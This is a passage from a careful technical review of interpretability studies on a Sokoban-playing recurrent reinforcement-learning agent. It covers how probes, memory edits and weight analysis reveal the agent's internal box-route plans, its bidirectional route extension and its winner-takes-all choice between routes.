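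Some cycles probably have other causes. About a quarter of the early cycles remain after six thinking steps. In DRC(1,1), which Garriga-Alonso and colleagues believe makes more accidental cycles, about 40% remain. They also designed a level with two equally good routes. The agent took three steps along one, came back and took the other. This looks more like a change of plan than a way to gain time, although it would also count as a cycle.

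The agent's pacing does not imply that it decides to stop and think. A probe trained to detect whether the agent was in a cycle reached an F1 score of only 31%, compared with 13% for always answering yes, so the network does not seem to keep a clear record that it is pacing. Training could produce the behaviour without such a record. If the agent tends to pace while its plan is unfinished, and pacing leads to more solved levels, training will preserve the tendency.

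Newer work makes it more plausible that the agent uses the extra steps to finish a computation. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) trained similar agents that run through their layers only once per action, and compared versions that carry their memory from step to step with versions that do not. With the smallest computing budget, the best agent with carried memory had four layers, while the best one without it needed eight and did much worse. They then used probes to read the planned movements of two larger agents with carried memory. The four-layer agent began with the more complete plan, but the two-layer agent caught up over the next few steps and performed almost equally well. An agent can benefit from this without walking in circles, because any long walk to a box gives it time to continue the computation.

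### Other explanations for the same behaviour

The DRC counts as planning under the behavioural standard of Guez and colleagues. They preferred that standard because they doubted that a definition of planning should exclude a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly. But if a plan is a sequence of future actions represented inside the network, none of the results on performance, thinking time or pacing establishes that the DRC has one. They all show that it performs a useful multi-step computation, but that computation may not be planning.

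The corridor level illustrates another. Suppose the network marks the square of every box not yet on a target, and the mark spreads to neighbouring open squares at each tick. After enough ticks, the mark reaches the mouth of the corridor, and a learned rule against blocking marked squares stops the agent from making the fatal push. This network would succeed only if it could wait before moving, and longer corridors would require longer waits. Training might even teach it to pace, because a few wasted steps would give the mark time to arrive. Yet the network would represent only a fact about the present board, and no sequence of future actions.

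Decoded plans improve faster during cycles, which counts somewhat against this alternative, but that evidence depends on a probe and not on behaviour alone. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers have to read the network's memory while the agent waits, and then edit it.

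## Reading and changing the Sokoban agent's plan

If the DRC forms a plan while it waits, researchers should be able to read that plan from its memory, and editing the plan should change where the agent goes. Bush and colleagues tested both predictions on a DRC(3,3) that they trained for 250 million steps and that solves 97.3% of unseen levels.

### Two directions for every square

The agent's memory has the same layout as the board, so Bush and colleagues guessed that it stores its plan as a kind of map. They defined two concepts, each of which gives every square one of five labels (up, down, left, right or never):

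- **Agent approach direction:** the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never" if it won't do so again before the level ends.
- **Box push direction:** the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never" if it won't push one off again.

Suppose a box is two squares to the left of a target and the agent is about to push it there. The box's square and the square between it and the target have the push direction "right", while the target has "never". After the first push, the box's original square changes to "never", unless another box will pass through it later. These labels depend on the agent's later moves, so nobody can assign them until the level is over.

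The main probes are very small. To label a square, a probe reads only the 32 numbers that one layer's memory holds for that square and computes a score for each of the five labels. It uses the same 160 learned weights for every square. A larger version reads a 3 by 3 block of squares.

For comparison, the researchers trained probes of the same two sizes on the board itself. A one-square probe of this kind can learn that the agent never enters a wall, but it has no information about anything outside the square. Most squares have the label "never", so a probe could be right most of the time by always giving that answer. The researchers therefore used the macro F1 score, which averages the F1 scores of the five labels and gives each label equal weight. These are the averages for the second of the agent's three layers, where the one-square probes do best:

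| What the probe reads | Agent approach direction | Box push direction |
|---|---|---|
| Board, one square | 23% | 25% |
| Board, 3 by 3 squares | 46% | 52% |
| Agent's memory, one square | 86% | 93% |
| Agent's memory, 3 by 3 squares | 89% | 95% |

Reading the neighbouring squares doubles the score of the board probes but hardly helps the memory probes, which suggests that the memory for each square already contains the direction for that square. The comparison is fairly lenient, though, because a linear probe that reads nine squares of the board can't trace a route around a wall. We can't infer from its low score how well another computation over the whole board would predict the agent's moves. Comparing against an untrained copy of the network, as Jenner and colleagues did for Leela, would have been a stricter test.

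Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent stores a timed list of actions, one for each of the next ten steps. The probes for this list read a layer's entire memory and had 64 times as many weights, yet they did only slightly better than probes that read the board. The agent seems to store where things will move but not when. This still fits Taufeeque and colleagues' definition of a plan, which requires only that the network's state give an action when combined with a later state of the game. Once a box reaches a square, the direction stored there gives the next push.

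### Routes that form while the agent waits

When drawn as arrows on the board, the decoded directions mostly form connected routes from particular boxes to particular targets. The routes often contain errors, which the agent almost always corrects in later steps. The box routes have fewer errors than the agent's own path, where most errors are in how the agent will walk between pushes. Bush and colleagues therefore suspect that the agent mainly plans the box routes and then adds its own movements where it needs them.

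They then made the agent wait for five thinking steps (15 extra ticks) in each of 1,000 levels and decoded the arrows after every tick. The macro F1 score rose over the 15 ticks in all three layers. This score measures how well the arrows match what the agent later does, although they treat it as a measure of the plan's quality. An agent that settled on a losing route and followed it would score just as well. The rise shows that the agent is settling on a course of action, and the additional levels it solves are the evidence that this course is better.

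In the corridor levels, pushing the near box onto its target blocks the way to the far one. Bush and colleagues built versions with corridors of different lengths. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no thinking steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, two when it was 10 and three when it was 14. In the examples with the longest corridors, the decoded path at first leads straight into the near box, which would push it onto the target. During the thinking steps, a path grows backwards from the far end of the corridor. When it reaches the target at the corridor's mouth, the arrow at the near box changes, and the agent plans to push the box out of the way.

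We would expect this from planning, but it could also happen if the network merely spread a mark from the far box. The arrows have directions, which such a mark would not need, but the network might never use those directions.

The researchers also edited the agent's memory in the 200 corridor levels that it never solves without thinking steps. In the second layer, writing an arrow into the corridor's mouth, as if the agent were going to enter there, was highly successful at getting the agent to solve levels without thinking steps. Writing an arrow on the near box, to push it aside, worked no better in that layer than random edits. In the third layer, the arrow on the box worked much better than the one at the mouth. Bush and colleagues infer that the network detects the conflict between the two movements in the second layer or on the way to the third. The results hint that the layers do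 different jobs, but the arrow at the mouth could also have worked by stopping the agent from blocking the corridor. An edit that changes the direction of a movement is needed to rule this out.

### Writing a different route into the memory

Bush and colleagues edited the memory with the same vectors that their probes use for reading. Let $g_{x,y}$ be the 32 numbers that a layer holds for the square $(x,y)$, and $w_k$ the probe's weights for the label $k$. The edit is

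$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k.$$

Since the probe's score for the label is $w_k \cdot g_{x,y}$, the edit raises that score by $\|w_k\|^2$. If the agent uses the same representation as the probe, it should act as if $k$ were part of its plan.

They designed two types of level in which the agent normally takes a short route but could also succeed by a longer one. In Agent-Shortcut levels, the agent has two ways to walk to the part of the board that contains all the boxes and targets. In Box-Shortcut levels, three boxes are already next to targets, and there are two routes for the fourth. They designed 25 levels of each type and made eight versions of each level by rotation and reflection, which gives 200 levels per type.

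The edit had two parts. At every step, the researchers added the vector for "never" to the squares of the short route. They also added one arrow that pointed the agent or the box along the long route, and kept adding it until the agent had made that move. An edit counted as a success only if the agent went on to solve the level by the long route. As a control, they used random vectors of similar length. These are the success rates, averaged over five sets of vectors:

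| Edited layer | Agent route, probe's vectors | Agent route, random vectors | Box route, probe's vectors | Box route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well at changing the agent's route, but their results varied widely. In the third layer, the standard deviation over the five sets was 37.9 points, so at least one set must have diverted the agent often. The random vectors probably did well partly because these levels offer only two routes. Any edit that steers the agent away from the short route may send it along the other, even if the edit doesn't correspond to anything specific that the network represents.

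In a further test, Bush and colleagues left out the "never" vectors and added only arrows. The success rate fell in both types of level, but much more when they were trying to change the agent's route than the box's. They suggest that the agent chooses its walking path largely by avoiding squares labelled "never", and that it plans box routes differently. The box results are better evidence that the stored directions matter, because a mark without a direction could explain why the agent avoids a square, but not why an arrow on a box makes the agent push it a particular way.

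The edits also seem to have changed the rest of the plan. In the examples, the arrows decoded after four steps follow the long route well beyond the squares the researchers edited. This suggests that the network extended its plan from the new arrow, rather than following the arrow for only one move.

### Plans and thinking time during training

If the agent uses these representations to benefit from thinking time, the representations and the benefit should appear at about the same point in training. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the agent after every million steps for the first 50 million and trained new probes for each copy. They counted how many more of 1,000 medium levels each copy solved when given five thinking steps. Copies with higher probe scores tended to benefit more from the extra time, and the benefit became reliable only once the representations were fairly well developed.

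That correlation alone is weak evidence, because many abilities improve together early in training. The researchers also measured how much each copy's decoded plan improved between the first and last of the 15 extra ticks. The copies whose plans improved were also the ones that solved more levels because of the extra ticks. This evidence is more specific because it links the plan to the behaviour that made people suspect planning, though it still comes from one training run.

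### The same test on ordinary hard levels

Taufeeque and colleagues ran a similar study at about the same time and adapted some of their probes from Bush's work. (Garriga-Alonso worked on both studies.) They criticised the handmade levels as too simple to require much long-term planning. Their own tests used the standard set of hard levels, which a greedy player can't solve, and a DRC(3,3) that they had trained for about 2 billion steps.

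Their probe for box directions reads the state of all three layers at a square and has an F1 score of 86.4%. It had already predicted at least 90% of box pushes 50 steps before they happened, in a game where a typical level takes about 30 steps. Such early predictions make it hard to explain the arrows as a simple reaction to the boxes' immediate surroundings. The probe for the agent's own direction was less accurate, at 72.3%.

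To test whether the agent uses these directions, the researchers edited the square where the box or the agent currently was. They raised the probe's score for a chosen direction to a fixed target and set the scores for the other labels to zero. They then measured the causal effect, which is the share of cases in which the agent's action changed accordingly:

| Edited direction | Average over all alternatives | Best of three alternatives |
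|---|---|---|
| Box push | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent movement | 7.1% | 20.7% |

For the "best" column, Taufeeque and colleagues tried all three other directions and counted a success if any worked. They introduced this measure because the agent seemed to resist edits that would obviously ruin the level. For example, it wouldn't push a box against a wall if the box had to come away from it later.

This is a reasonable explanation, but the higher figures don't do much to support it. With three attempts, the chance of at least one success goes up anyway. If each attempt worked independently 49.3% of the time, at least one would work in

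$$1 - (1 - 0.493)^3 \approx 87\%$$

of cases, which is slightly more than the 82.5% they observed. The same calculation for the agent's movement gives about 20%, almost exactly the observed figure. To confirm that the agent resists ruinous pushes, one would have to compare the success rates of harmful and harmless edits directly.

### Why the two sets of figures differ

The two studies measured quite different things when they tried to change the agent's own movements, so their success rates can't be compared directly. Bush and colleagues redirected the agent in up to 98.8% of levels, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues did so in 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% with three attempts.

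Much of the gap probably comes from what the agent was doing at the time. While it pushes a box, its movement follows from the box's route, so a separate arrow for the agent adds little. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* confirms that the agent's own directions affect its choice only when it is not pushing a box. In Agent-Shortcut levels, the agent has to walk to the boxes before it can push anything, which is when its own arrows should matter. The hard-level test included both pushing and walking. Taufeeque and colleagues also built a simple level with two equally good paths, where their edits to the agent's direction did determine which one it took.

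The alternatives were also better in the handmade levels. Bush's long routes still solve the level, so an agent that checks its plan has no strong reason to reject them, but a randomly chosen push on a hard level will often make the solution longer or impossible. The DRC usually returned to a better plan as soon as Taufeeque and colleagues stopped enforcing a poor one. An agent that keeps revising its plan should do this, so a low success rate doesn't necessarily mean it ignores the representation.

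The two teams also changed different amounts of the plan. Bush and colleagues suppressed the whole short route and repeated the edit at every step. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the current square, so the agent's memory of the other squares still contained the old route. They suggest this contradiction may have caused some of the failures. But they also report that adding the probe's vector was not enough to have any effect on hard levels, which required their more precise edit. Bush and colleagues' high success rates may therefore depend on levels where a fairly crude edit is enough.

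*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* found that the probes also give weight to parts of the memory that merely correlate with the plan. Editing the relevant parts directly raised the best-case effect to 86.3% for boxes and 53.2% for the agent.

There is good evidence that the agent internally represents a plan for its boxes and that this plan influences its actions. The probe predicts the pushes long in advance, and editing the stored direction changes about half of them, even on hard levels, where most edits call for bad moves. The evidence for a similar plan of the agent's own path is good only for the stretches between pushes.

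### Whether the agent searches

Bush and colleagues think the routes' growth strongly resembles a parallel search from both ends. Some routes extend from a box towards a target, while others extend from a target back towards a box, until the two meet. Several routes can grow in the same tick, because the network applies its filters to every square at once. Searching from both ends is often efficient, and Sokoban suits it unusually well because the boxes and targets are obvious places to start.

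In some examples, the agent also seems to evaluate its routes. In one level, the first decoded route pushes a box down into a corridor, where the agent could no longer get behind it to push it sideways. Within the next few ticks, a longer route replaces this one. In another level, the agent first plans to push two boxes to the same target, although one of them can't reach any other target. By the fifth tick, the agent plans to push the other box to a different target.

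Changing the board during play is a more demanding test. In five levels, the researchers added a wall across a planned route after the first step, and the agent found a new route around it every time. In another five, they removed a wall to open a shortcut, but the agent used it in only three. They conjecture that the agent treats some routes as finished and stops looking for improvements. This would sensibly save computation, but it would also mean that the agent doesn't keep comparing its route with every alternative.

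The agent even plans routes from boxes to targets on boards where the agent itself is missing, so it can connect the two without having a position of its own. In some of these levels the routes later disappear, and nobody has explained why. All these examples, five of each pattern, come from levels that the researchers designed by hand to make the plans easy to see. They show that the agent can repair its routes in these ways, but not how often it does.

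Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not search, as they define it. Like Bush, they saw the agent revise its plans, but they found no sign that it held several plans at once or had a mechanism for comparing their values.

Their main test looked for those values by training probes to predict the network's estimate of future reward from its memory. A probe that read a whole layer explained 97.7 to 99.7% of the variation. Probes that read one square at a time explained 41.0 to 79.2%. The researchers checked by eye whether these single-square readings gave the values of different plans, and found no such pattern. A probe that read only the average activity across the board did almost as well as the one that read the whole layer. They think the averaging probe was probably just counting the squares the agent still had to cross, a number that almost determines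 the future reward. This total reflects how much work is left in the current plan, but it can't be used to choose between two routes for a box.

They also compared the agent with A*, a standard search algorithm. The number of thinking steps the agent needed for a level hardly correlated with the number of positions A* had to examine. This is only weak evidence against search, because A* examines positions of the whole board one after another, while in Bush's account the network extends several box routes at once. A level could easily be hard for one method and easy for the other.

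Both teams' direction probes give each square a single label, so if the network were comparing "down" with "right" for the same box, the decoded map would show only the stronger of the two. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* later examined the network's weights and found a mechanism that chooses between conflicting routes, so the earlier failure to find a comparison is much weaker evidence against one.

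### Larger levels

The DRC's recurrent layers are convolutional and can process boards of any size, but its final component, which chooses the move, accepts only boards of the training size. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore replaced this component with simple probes that predict the next move at each square and a formula that combines their predictions into one move. They fitted the formula on 3,000 ordinary levels without retraining the recurrent layers.

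The modified agent chose the same move as the original about 78% of the time on medium levels. It was then tested on public collections of Sokoban puzzles, many with larger boards or more boxes than the training levels. The training boards measured 10 by 10, including the outer walls. The agent solved 221 of 486 puzzles that were no larger than that, 38 of 203 that were larger in one dimension, and 64 of 484 that were larger in both. The largest puzzles it solved had three to four times the area and number of boxes of the training levels, and one of them needed 128 thinking steps.

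The agent solved only 13% of the puzzles that are larger in both dimensions, but many of these are hard for people too, and the replacement for its final component was crude. The results suggest that the recurrent layers do most of the planning and that their method isn't tied to one size of board. The method does have limits. A search program with enough memory could solve larger versions of an easy but long zigzag level by running for longer, but the agent solved every size up to 15 by 15 and failed from 16 by 16 upwards, however much time it had.

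### Other networks and another game

The plan representation does not depend on DRC(3,3)'s exact number of layers and ticks. Bush and colleagues found similar representations in an agent with one layer and nine ticks, and in one with nine layers and one tick. Like an ordinary recurrent network, the nine-layer agent gets no extra ticks before each move. It solved 94.2% of unseen levels, and thinking steps helped it solve another 5.3% of medium levels. Edits with the probes' vectors steered both agents.

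Recurrence does not seem to be necessary either. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a box-direction probe on all the layers of a ResNet, which reached an F1 score of 84.5%, close to the DRC's. The decoded plan improved from layer to layer, at least through the early layers. It did not improve from one step to the next, as expected, because the network starts afresh at each step.

Bush and colleagues saw the same thing in a deeper ResNet with 24 blocks. Its box directions became easier to decode until about the 10th block and its own directions until about the 16th, which again suggests that it works out the box routes first. Their edits worked very well in the first block, even though the probes were less accurate there than in later blocks. They suggest that the network forms a rough plan at once and then refines it, so an early edit has the most time to take effect. The ResNet results, which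 Bush and colleagues call preliminary in the slides for their conference talk, suggest that a network can build a route within a single forward pass, as Leela would have to.

There is much less evidence from outside Sokoban. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) on Mini PacMan, in which the agent eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it. Eating a pill lets it eat the ghosts for a while. They had trouble decoding the agent approach direction, which had worked in Sokoban, but after some experimentation they found that probes could predict which squares the agent would visit within the next 16 steps. The decoded squares tend to form connected paths, often towards a pill or a ghost the agent can currently eat, and the paths change a lot as the ghosts move.

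The researchers could not tell whether the agent stores the direction of each movement or only the squares it will visit, and they report no edits to test whether it uses either. Sixteen steps is also short enough that a probe could do fairly well from the positions of nearby food, pills and ghosts. The result is a reason to repeat the full experiment in other games, but it doesn't yet show that the agent plans in Mini PacMan.

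## How the Sokoban network builds and chooses its plan

Probes can read the DRC's planned routes, but they can't show how the network computes a route or why it chooses one over another. That requires studying the weights, the numbers that are set in training and stay fixed during play. *Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studies the weights of the DRC(3,3) that Taufeeque and colleagues had probed in 2024. It appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The paper partly reverse-engineers the network, explaining quite well how the network finds a route for one box but much less well how it coordinates four.

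### Path channels

The network's memory has 32 numbers per square in each of its three layers, so 96 in total. Taking the same number from every square gives a map of the board, which researchers call a channel. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels by hand and found that most have a meaning they could put into words. In one channel, for example, a high activation on a square means that if a box is there, the agent will push it down. They sorted the channels as follows:

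| Group | Channels | What the channels store |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Squares where a box will move in one particular direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | Squares where the agent will move in one particular direction |
| Combined path | 29 | Movements in two or more directions |
| Next action | 8 | The move the agent is about to make |
| Entities | 8 | Mostly the positions of targets |
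| Unlabelled | 21 | Unclear |

The path channels are the 59 channels for box movement, agent movement and combined paths.

Labels that people assign by eye can be wrong, so the researchers tried to reproduce each channel's activations from simple features of the present board and of the moves the agent went on to make. For the box-movement channels, the reproductions had an average correlation of 66% with the real activations, compared with 21% using the present board alone. For the agent-movement channels, the figures were 51% and 13%. These channels therefore store a lot about the future, although the simple features leave much of their activity unexplained.

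The network needs more than one map per direction. Suppose that one box will soon cross a square to the right, and another will later cross it downwards. If "right" and "down" were both active there, the first box might go the wrong way. The network avoids this by using short-term channels for roughly the next 10 steps and long-term channels for roughly 10 to 50 steps ahead. The later "down" stays in a long-term channel until the first box has passed, when the network transfers it to the short-term channels. Seven of the 20 box-movement channels are long-term.

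To test whether these channels really carry the plan from one step to the next, the researchers erased only the long-term memory of selected channels. The solve rate on medium levels fell as follows:

| Channels that lost their memory | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The random 37 are the important control, because erasing 59 channels could do more damage than erasing 37 regardless of what they store. Erasing path channels is still about four times as harmful as erasing the same number of other channels. The network normally solves 76.6% of these levels, so if the drops are relative to that rate, it still solves about 32% without a remembered plan, presumably because it can often rebuild enough of the plan at each step. The other channels also carry something useful between steps,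 but nobody has worked out exactly what.

The network holds its plan mainly in the layers' output, $h$, rather than in each layer's cell state, $c$, where the architecture would suggest. When the researchers replaced $c$ with its average at the start of each step, the solve rate fell by only 21%, but when they replaced $h$ in the same way, the network solved nothing. The plan therefore survives mostly by passing through the network's filters again at every tick, and the filters change it each time.

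Turning a plan into a move is comparatively simple. The agent has to stand above a box to push it down, so one set of weights copies "down" from the box-movement channel to the agent-movement channel, one square higher. Next-action channels then pick out the movement stored on the agent's own square and spread it across the whole board for the final component to read. The researchers could make the agent take a different move in about 99% of cases by editing these channels.

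### Building a route

The network starts building a route in its encoder, the two convolutional layers that process the picture of the board. These layers are linear, so the researchers could combine them with the weights that follow into a single 9 by 9 filter for each channel and see which parts of the picture activate that channel. The filters for "right" mostly activate squares to the right of a box and squares to the left of a target. This gives the network the start of a route at the box and the end of a route at the target.

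Plan extension kernels, as Taufeeque and colleagues call them, then lengthen both pieces. A kernel is the small grid of weights through which one channel influences another channel, or itself at the next tick. If "right" is active on a square, the forward kernel activates "right" on the next square to the right, and the backward kernel activates it on the square to the left. Routes can therefore grow forward from a box and backward from a target at the same time. Turn kernels pass activation from one direction to another, for example from "down" to "right". They have smaller weights than the kernels for going straight, so a route usually turns only when it can't continue straight.

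The network applies the same kernels on every square, including walls. To stop routes at obstacles and targets, the encoder and the entity channels add negative values there, which cancel the activation that would otherwise spread further. Each layer has its own path channels, so a route can grow by several squares per step. On one 20 by 20 level, the routes extended 7 to 10 squares from both the box and the target within the first four steps.

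When a route runs into a dead end, the network has to abandon it. The backward kernel passes back negative activations as well as positive ones, so the negative value at the wall spreads back along the route, weakening one square after another. In the 20 by 20 level, a route leads from a first junction through a second one and into a wall. The negative value spreads back until "right" can become active at the first junction, and the new route from there meets the one growing back from the target.

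The researchers tested this by changing the negative activations at the wall to positive ones. The network then stopped backtracking and tried to connect the two pieces through the wall. They repeated the edit on 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan had lost more than half its activation in one step, just after a neighbouring square had turned negative. The edit prevented the loss in 85% of cases in the long-term channels and 49% in the short-term ones. They think the short-term figure is lower because negative values there also come from other mechanisms, such as the choice between routes. Since they selected moments that looked like backtracking, the test shows what usually causes such losses in the long-term channels, but not how often the network backtracks.

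These findings make the case for planning from both ends much stronger. Bush and colleagues had inferred it from pictures of decoded plans. The kernels are more direct evidence than any set of pictures, because the network applies the same weights in every level. Planning from both ends is also apparently easy to miss. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of AI agents a trained box-pushing agent, but no web access, and asked them whether it plans. The teams recovered 75.8% of the main findings by Bush and colleagues on average, but not that the agent plans from both ends. They were good at finding things to probe and worse at explaining the mechanism.

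The kernels also help rule out the alternative explanation from the corridor levels, that the network merely spreads a directionless mark from each box. Such a mark would spread equally to every open neighbour, but the kernels extend "right" along a row and "down" along a column. The network therefore does use the directions that the probes found.

### Two equal routes, tick by tick

Taufeeque and colleagues illustrate the choice between routes with a level in which a box can reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. The grid below is a simplified version. There are walls below row 4 and to the right of column 4, and enough floor above and to the left for the agent to get behind the box. The arrows show both routes once they are complete:

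| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | Box: ↓ and → | → | → | ↓ |
| **Row 2** | ↓ | | | ↓ |
| **Row 3** | ↓ | | | ↓ |
| **Row 4** | → | → | → | Target |

The original example takes about eight ticks, a little under three steps:

1. By the second tick, parts of both routes are visible because the encoder has activated squares near the box and the target. In the simplified grid, these might be "down" in rows 1 and 2 of column 1, "right" in columns 1 and 2 of row 1, and the last arrow before the target on each side. On the box's own square, "down" and "right" are about equally strong.
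2. Over the next few ticks, the extension kernels fill the gaps. In column 1, "down" spreads to row 3. In row 4, "right" spreads back from column 3 to column 2 and then to column 1. When the downward piece reaches row 4, the wall stops it, and a turn kernel adds to the "right" that is already arriving there from the target. The other route fills in the same way.
3. At the sixth tick, "down" wins on the box's square and "right" fades there.
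4. The rest of the plan goes on developing until about the eighth tick, while the losing route loses its activation.

A winner-takes-all mechanism makes the choice at the sixth tick. In the short-term channels, the signal for each direction strengthens itself and weakens the signals for other directions on the same square. The long-term channels are not part of this competition, so a plan for later moves can survive while the network chooses its current move.

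A small calculation shows why even a tie doesn't last. By the end of training, the average weight from a direction to itself is about 0.5, and the average weight from one direction to another is about −0.2. In this network, "down" strengthens itself slightly more than "right" does. Let $d$ and $r$ be the activations of "down" and "right" on the box's square, and suppose that the self-strengthening weights are 0.52 and 0.48. Leaving out everything else that affects the square, one round gives

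$$d' = 0.52\,d - 0.2\,r, \qquad r' = 0.48\,r - 0.2\,d.$$

If both start at 1, then $d' = 0.32$ and $r' = 0.28$, so "right" is now 87.5% as strong as "down". The gap widens with every round, because the stronger direction takes more from the weaker one than it loses to it. The table also shows what happens without the suppressing weights of −0.2:

| Round | "Right" as a share of "down" | The same without suppression |
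|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 88% | 92% |
| 2 | 64% | 85% |
| 3 | 27% | 79% |
| 4 | below zero | 73% |

The real network behaves similarly. When the researchers set the weights between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, the network could no longer suppress the route that goes right first, and both routes stayed active. This is good evidence that these connections determine which route the network chooses, at least in this level, which the researchers built for the test. Testing ordinary levels would show how often the network has to make such a choice and how many levels it fails without these connections.

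### A partial transition model

A classical search program for Sokoban would use a transition model, which takes a board and a push and returns the new board. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the extension kernels do something similar. A box that moves right ends up one square to the right, and the kernel for "right" passes activation to that square. Together with the negative values at walls, the kernels mostly extend routes through moves that the game allows.

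This knowledge is stored in the network's weights, so the network can use it for future pushes as well as the present one. That is surprising in an agent that never had to predict the next board. But the knowledge covers how one box moves, not how the whole board changes. A search program could work out the board after the first box reaches its target, then plan for the second box on that board. The DRC has no single representation of such a future board and plans for each box separately.

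The difference matters in Sokoban because the hard part is often keeping the boxes out of each other's way. The long-term channels let the routes of two boxes overlap, but they don't explain how the network determines that the first box will be gone before the second arrives. The version published at ICLR describes the kernels as representing only "part of" a transition model, while the earlier title referred to "a transition model and value function".

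### Activations that work a little like values

The comparison with a value function is looser. A search program uses a value function to estimate how good a state or plan is, then chooses based on those estimates. In the DRC, the activations of the path channels partly fill this role. A route loses activation if it leads into a wall and gains activation if it connects to a segment extending backward from the target, and the network chooses the direction with the stronger activation. Other parts of the network can influence the choice by adding or subtracting activation along a route.

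However, the same activation has to represent both that a movement is in the plan and how strongly the network favours it. No single number represents the value of a whole route. The squares along a route can have different activations, which influence each other until they settle, and each layer has its own set of activations. This may be why the 2024 probes found no stored value for each plan.

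The activations don't measure expected reward either. The agent loses 0.1 reward for every step, so a good value function would favour shorter routes. To test this, the researchers built a level with one route of 13 squares and one of 7, and started the network with both routes almost complete. When each lacked two squares, the network chose the longer route, because it reached the target in a straight line and so arrived with a higher activation. When the longer route lacked three squares and the shorter one lacked two, the network chose the shorter one.

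So the network favours the route that connects first, and uses the strength of the connection to settle close cases. Normally both routes start from nothing and grow at about the same speed, so the shorter one connects first. The network gets short routes without representing their length, much as breadth-first search, which explores outwards one step at a time, finds a shortest path without comparing the lengths of complete paths. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, in *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, the slides for their conference talk, call what they found "sort of a value function", which seems about right. The published abstract does not use the term at all. (The slides also present the network as a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer, which is a further claim.)

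### Repairing the plan on larger boards

If the account is right, it should explain some of the network's failures, such as the DRC's inability to solve very large levels even with plenty of time. Maps of its path channels on a 40 by 40 level show that the activation fades as a route gets longer, and the plan doesn't get beyond 10 to 15 squares. Training used only 10 by 10 boards, so it never required weights strong enough for longer distances.

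Suppose that each extension passes on 90% of the activation. After 10 squares, 35% is left, and after 30 squares only 4%. If we multiply the weights by 1.2, each extension passes on 108%, so the signal no longer fades. The network's built-in limits on activations keep it from growing forever. The real network is more complicated, but Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update and maintain the hidden state by 1.2, without retraining, and the network then solved the 40 by 40 level. It also solved zigzag levels up to 25 by 25 instead of 15 by 15.

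Raising the factor to 1.4 made the plan on the 40 by 40 level get stuck in a loop and stop backtracking, while activations elsewhere changed chaotically from step to step. This also makes sense if backtracking depends on a balance, since negative values can't easily erase a route that sustains itself too strongly. One passage in the ICLR version gives 1.4 as the factor that solved this level, but the more detailed account in the appendix gives 1.2 and shows 1.4 failing.

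The repair is impressive because it came from diagnosing what was going wrong inside the network. But it supports the general picture more than the details, because scaling only the kernels of the path channels, which the researchers say do most of the extending of the plan, worked less well than scaling the larger set.

### Four other training runs

A mechanism found in one network could be an accident of its random starting weights, so Taufeeque and colleagues examined four more DRC(3,3) networks from separate training runs. To save the time of labelling every channel by hand again, they wrote a program that labels a channel by how well the channel predicts future movements. On the original network, the program's labels for box and agent channels agreed moderately well with the hand-made ones (F1 score 73.7%).

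In the four new networks, the program found 21 to 28 box-movement channels and 6 to 8 agent-movement channels. All four had both short-term and long-term channels, and similar kernels for extending a route forwards and backwards. Most also had the clear winner-takes-all pattern, in which each direction strengthens itself and weakens the others, although some of the suppressing connections were weak. These similarities make it unlikely that the original network learned its method by accident. However, the comparison covers only channels and weights, and doesn't repeat the experiments that removed the connections. It also can't show whether a different architecture would learn the same method, because all five networks have a memory shaped like the board and filters that move information one square at a time.

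The researchers also followed the winner-takes-all connections through the original network's training. They used a score that compares the average weight from each direction to itself, $s$, with the average weight between different directions, $x$:

$$\frac{s - x}{|s| + |x|}.$$

The score rose from about −1 to +1 between roughly 10 and 19 million training steps, less than 1% of the way through training. Most of the benefit from thinking time also appears early, within the first 70 million steps. But the score reaches +1 as soon as $s$ is positive and $x$ is negative, however small they are. For example, if $s = 0.01$ and $x = -0.01$, the score is $0.02/0.02 = 1$. It therefore shows when the connections got the right signs, but not when they became strong enough to matter. They kept getting stronger long afterwards.

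### What remains unexplained

The largest gap in the account is how the network handles several boxes. The network sometimes pushes one box part of the way, works on another, then returns to the first, which saves walking. The account doesn't explain when it switches or how it chooses which box to move. Routes also tend to grow towards boxes and targets instead of in every possible direction, but only when the box and target are at most 10 to 15 squares apart. The account doesn't explain why.

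Some of the network's choices look arbitrary. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle can make the network choose a different plan, even when the change doesn't affect which plan is better. The 21 unlabelled channels may partly explain this. They seem to matter more on difficult levels, and Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that they contain rules of thumb that influence the plan through the path channels.

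The weights are also messier than the description suggests. The clear extension kernels are averages over many connections, and when the researchers plotted the individual kernels that connect box-down channels to each other, most did not show the ideal pattern. The average may still describe their combined effect, since the network adds up their contributions, but some of the individual kernels probably do other things too. A stronger test would be to keep only the mechanisms in the account and count how many levels the network still solves.

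### Whether this is search

Under the 2024 definition, the network must generate several plans, evaluate them and select the best to count as searching. At the time, Taufeeque and colleagues saw signs of search in the agent's behaviour, but they could not find several plans at once inside the network or anything that chose between them. For the route of a single box, the later work found most of what was missing. The network can represent two routes at once, strengthen or weaken them depending on whether they reach the target or run into a wall, and keep one. When a route fails, the network can backtrack and try another.

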